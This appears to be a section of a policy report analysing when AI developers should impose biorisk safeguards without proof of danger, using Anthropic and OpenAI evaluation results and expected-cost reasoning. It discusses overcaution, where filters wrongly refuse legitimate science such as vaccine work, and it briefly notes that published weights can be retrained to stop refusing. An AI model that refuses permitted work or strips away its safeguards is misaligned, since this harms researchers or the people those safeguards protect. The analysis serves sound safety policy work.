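In its 2025 trial of attack planning, Anthropic treated a ratio of 5 as a sign of significant additional risk and a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It cleared Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70.

Other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions.

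| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% reassuring, above 80% worrying | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Worrying at the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was an older model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Worrying if better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
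| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in some parts of an attack |

Anthropic's caution about the trial is easy to defend. If the trial's reported margin of ±13 points is the standard deviation between participants, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so its top is well above the limit of 2.8. Sonnet 4's interval ends at about 2.5. A rule that compared the top of the interval with the limit would therefore have produced the same two decisions. (If the margins are standard errors, the trial could not rule out a ratio of 2.8 for either model.) But Anthropic had not announced such a rule. It overrode its own limit to be more cautious, and without a definition of "close" it could later override a limit to be less cautious.

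In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's description of its decision as "precautionary and provisional" and ask whether labs' biorisk evaluations provide strong evidence at all. Anthropic later wrote that it uses filters against weapons-related requests on any model if it cannot rule out that the model could help attackers.

OpenAI reached a similar position. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June 2025, said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High level. In July it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rating as precautionary and explains that OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison lists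 no uplift trial for OpenAI either, which suggests that the company did not wait for one. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyber attacks, concluding from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a new model.

Both companies have voluntarily added safeguards without proof of danger, but a company under more commercial pressure could interpret the same evidence differently.

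### Comparing expected harm with cost

Instead of assigning a burden of proof, a decision-maker can compare the expected benefit of a safeguard with its cost. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that the safeguard would avert if it is, and C the cost of the safeguard. She should require the safeguard if:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

In the earlier example with likelihood ratios, an analyst ended with a probability of either 34% or 44%, depending on whether she counted the chat transcripts as new evidence. If the safeguard costs a tenth as much as the harm it would avert, she should require it whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Both figures are far above that, so she doesn't need to settle how to treat the transcripts. If the safeguard instead cost 40% as much as the harm, her decision would depend on how she treated them, because the threshold would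 fall between the two figures.

When the cut-off is 10%, another trial can change the decision only if it could bring the probability below 10%. The table shows how a null result would change the probability, depending on the trial's statistical power.

| Power of the new trial | Probability after a null result, starting from 34% | Starting from 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | 22% | 29% |
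| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 8% |

A small trial is unlikely to settle this decision. If "dangerous" means that AI doubles a completion rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 430 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

Even that trial might cost more than it saves. If the model starts with a 44% probability of being dangerous, the trial has about a 58% chance of a null result, after which the decision-maker would drop the safeguard and save C. But there is a 4.4% chance that the model is dangerous and the trial misses it, which would lead to a loss of H, or 10 × C. The expected saving is 0.58C − 0.44C, or about 0.14C, so the trial is worth running for this decision only if it costs less than about 14% of what the safeguard costs. It could still be valuable for other reasons, such as checking benchmarks that developers use on many models.

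The trial with 153 novices, which used Opus 4 among other models, appeared about nine months after Anthropic put its safeguards in place. Its result would lower a 50% belief in a doubling to about 29%, which is still too high to have justified removing a safeguard with a 10% cut-off.

The rule's main weakness is that it relies on H, the harm the safeguard would prevent if the model is dangerous, which no trial can measure. H depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how much damage they would do and how many of them could switch to another model. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm and a safeguard costs the equivalent of 10. If the safeguard would prevent all the harm, it is worth using when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 10%. If it would prevent only 36% of the harm because people switch to other models, that cut-off rises to 28%. If it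 would prevent only 9%, it isn't worth using even if the model is certain to be dangerous.

Very large estimates of H cause the opposite problem. An analyst who thinks the harm averted is 1,000 times the cost should require the safeguard at any probability above 0.1%. If she starts at 34%, only a null result from a trial with about 99.8% power would bring her below that threshold, so a trial could hardly ever change her mind. Someone who objects to the safeguard would do better to challenge her estimate of the harm than to run another trial.

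### The costs of acting early

Safeguards against misuse also block legitimate research. Suppose 10 out of every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.5% of the rest. For every million questions, it would block nine or ten dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Most of the mistaken refusals might be a minor nuisance, but a few could delay work on a vaccine. In his essay for METR, Righetti expects wrongly refused scientific questions to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

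Developers can reduce this burden by giving vetted researchers fuller access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics. It argues that societies need these capabilities to strengthen their defences faster than AI increases the risk. Less burdensome precautions also justify earlier action. If vetted access halved the burden of a safeguard, a 10% cut-off for acting would fall to 5%.

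A more difficult objection is that a temporary precaution can become permanent. A developer that acts because it cannot rule out danger may never be able to rule it out, since even a large trial cannot exclude every possible effect, and the question has to be answered again for the next model. Experience after release is little help, because attacks are so rare that a year without one is likely whether the safeguard worked or was never necessary.

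Company policies may not correct this by themselves. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment when the company strengthened a model's safeguards, but the assessment's stated purpose was to confirm that the model didn't need further safeguards. *Section 2* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released less than a year after Opus 4, probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons. That supports having safeguards on Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 needed them.

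The remedy is to decide in advance what would end a precaution. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. A developer could also set a review date and commit to relaxing a filter if, for example, a trial using a model without safeguards ruled out a doubling of novices' success rate. Without such a commitment, critics of the filter have no agreed result they can cite as grounds for relaxing it.

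### Releases that cannot be undone

A company cannot recall weights it has published, so the case for waiting for a trial is much stronger for published weights than for an online service. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and would cause one unit of harm per month, and that a trial that always gives the right answer takes eight months. If the company releases the model as an online service immediately, the expected harm before it can respond is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 units. If it publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the expected harm is 0.2 × 60, or 12 units. Waiting for the trial avoids this harm but gives up eight months of benefits. Assume that users could still have a protected online version if the trial showed that the model was dangerous. Waiting is then worthwhile if the benefits are below 0.2 units a month for the online service, or below 1.5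 units a month for the weights.

Participants in the trial should also use a version of the model with no safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests and run it without the company's filters. The developer needs a wider safety margin than it would for an online service, to allow for tools that outsiders later build around the model.

The code of practice mentions staged access as a compromise. A company could offer the model online while a trial runs, then publish the weights if the result is reassuring. For the months of the trial, users would lose only the extra benefits of having their own copy.

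Waiting achieves much less if an equally capable model is already available to download. The code partly reflects this by exempting models from its security requirements if they are less capable than one whose weights are public. One company's irreversible release therefore weakens the case for caution at every other company. This gives governments a reason to set a common rule for the first model to reach a new level of capability.

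### Safeguards built in advance

In his essay for METR, Righetti advises developers to build safeguards before trials show a need for them. He distinguishes between when to start developing a safeguard and when it has to work reliably. Filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that started only after an alarming trial result would have to leave its model unprotected for those months or delay its release.

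The decision rule sets a lower threshold for building a filter than for using it, because an unused filter blocks nobody's research. If building a filter costs a hundredth of the harm it would avert, a developer should start once the chance of needing it exceeds 1%. If the burden of using it is a tenth of that harm, the developer should wait until the chance exceeds 10%. OpenAI followed a similar sequence in 2025. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was increasing its safety testing because it expected successors to its o3 model to reach the High level. A month later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that rating.

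Righetti goes further and recommends using safeguards early, so that developers can improve them through stress tests and customers' complaints. He suspects that this would reduce both costs and mistaken refusals, but he offers no measurements. In the meantime, researchers would face refusals that might be unnecessary. A developer could learn much of the same by first running a filter that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. The developer could then count the false alarms before they affected any users, but would still need red-teamers to find out how easily an attacker could get past the filter.
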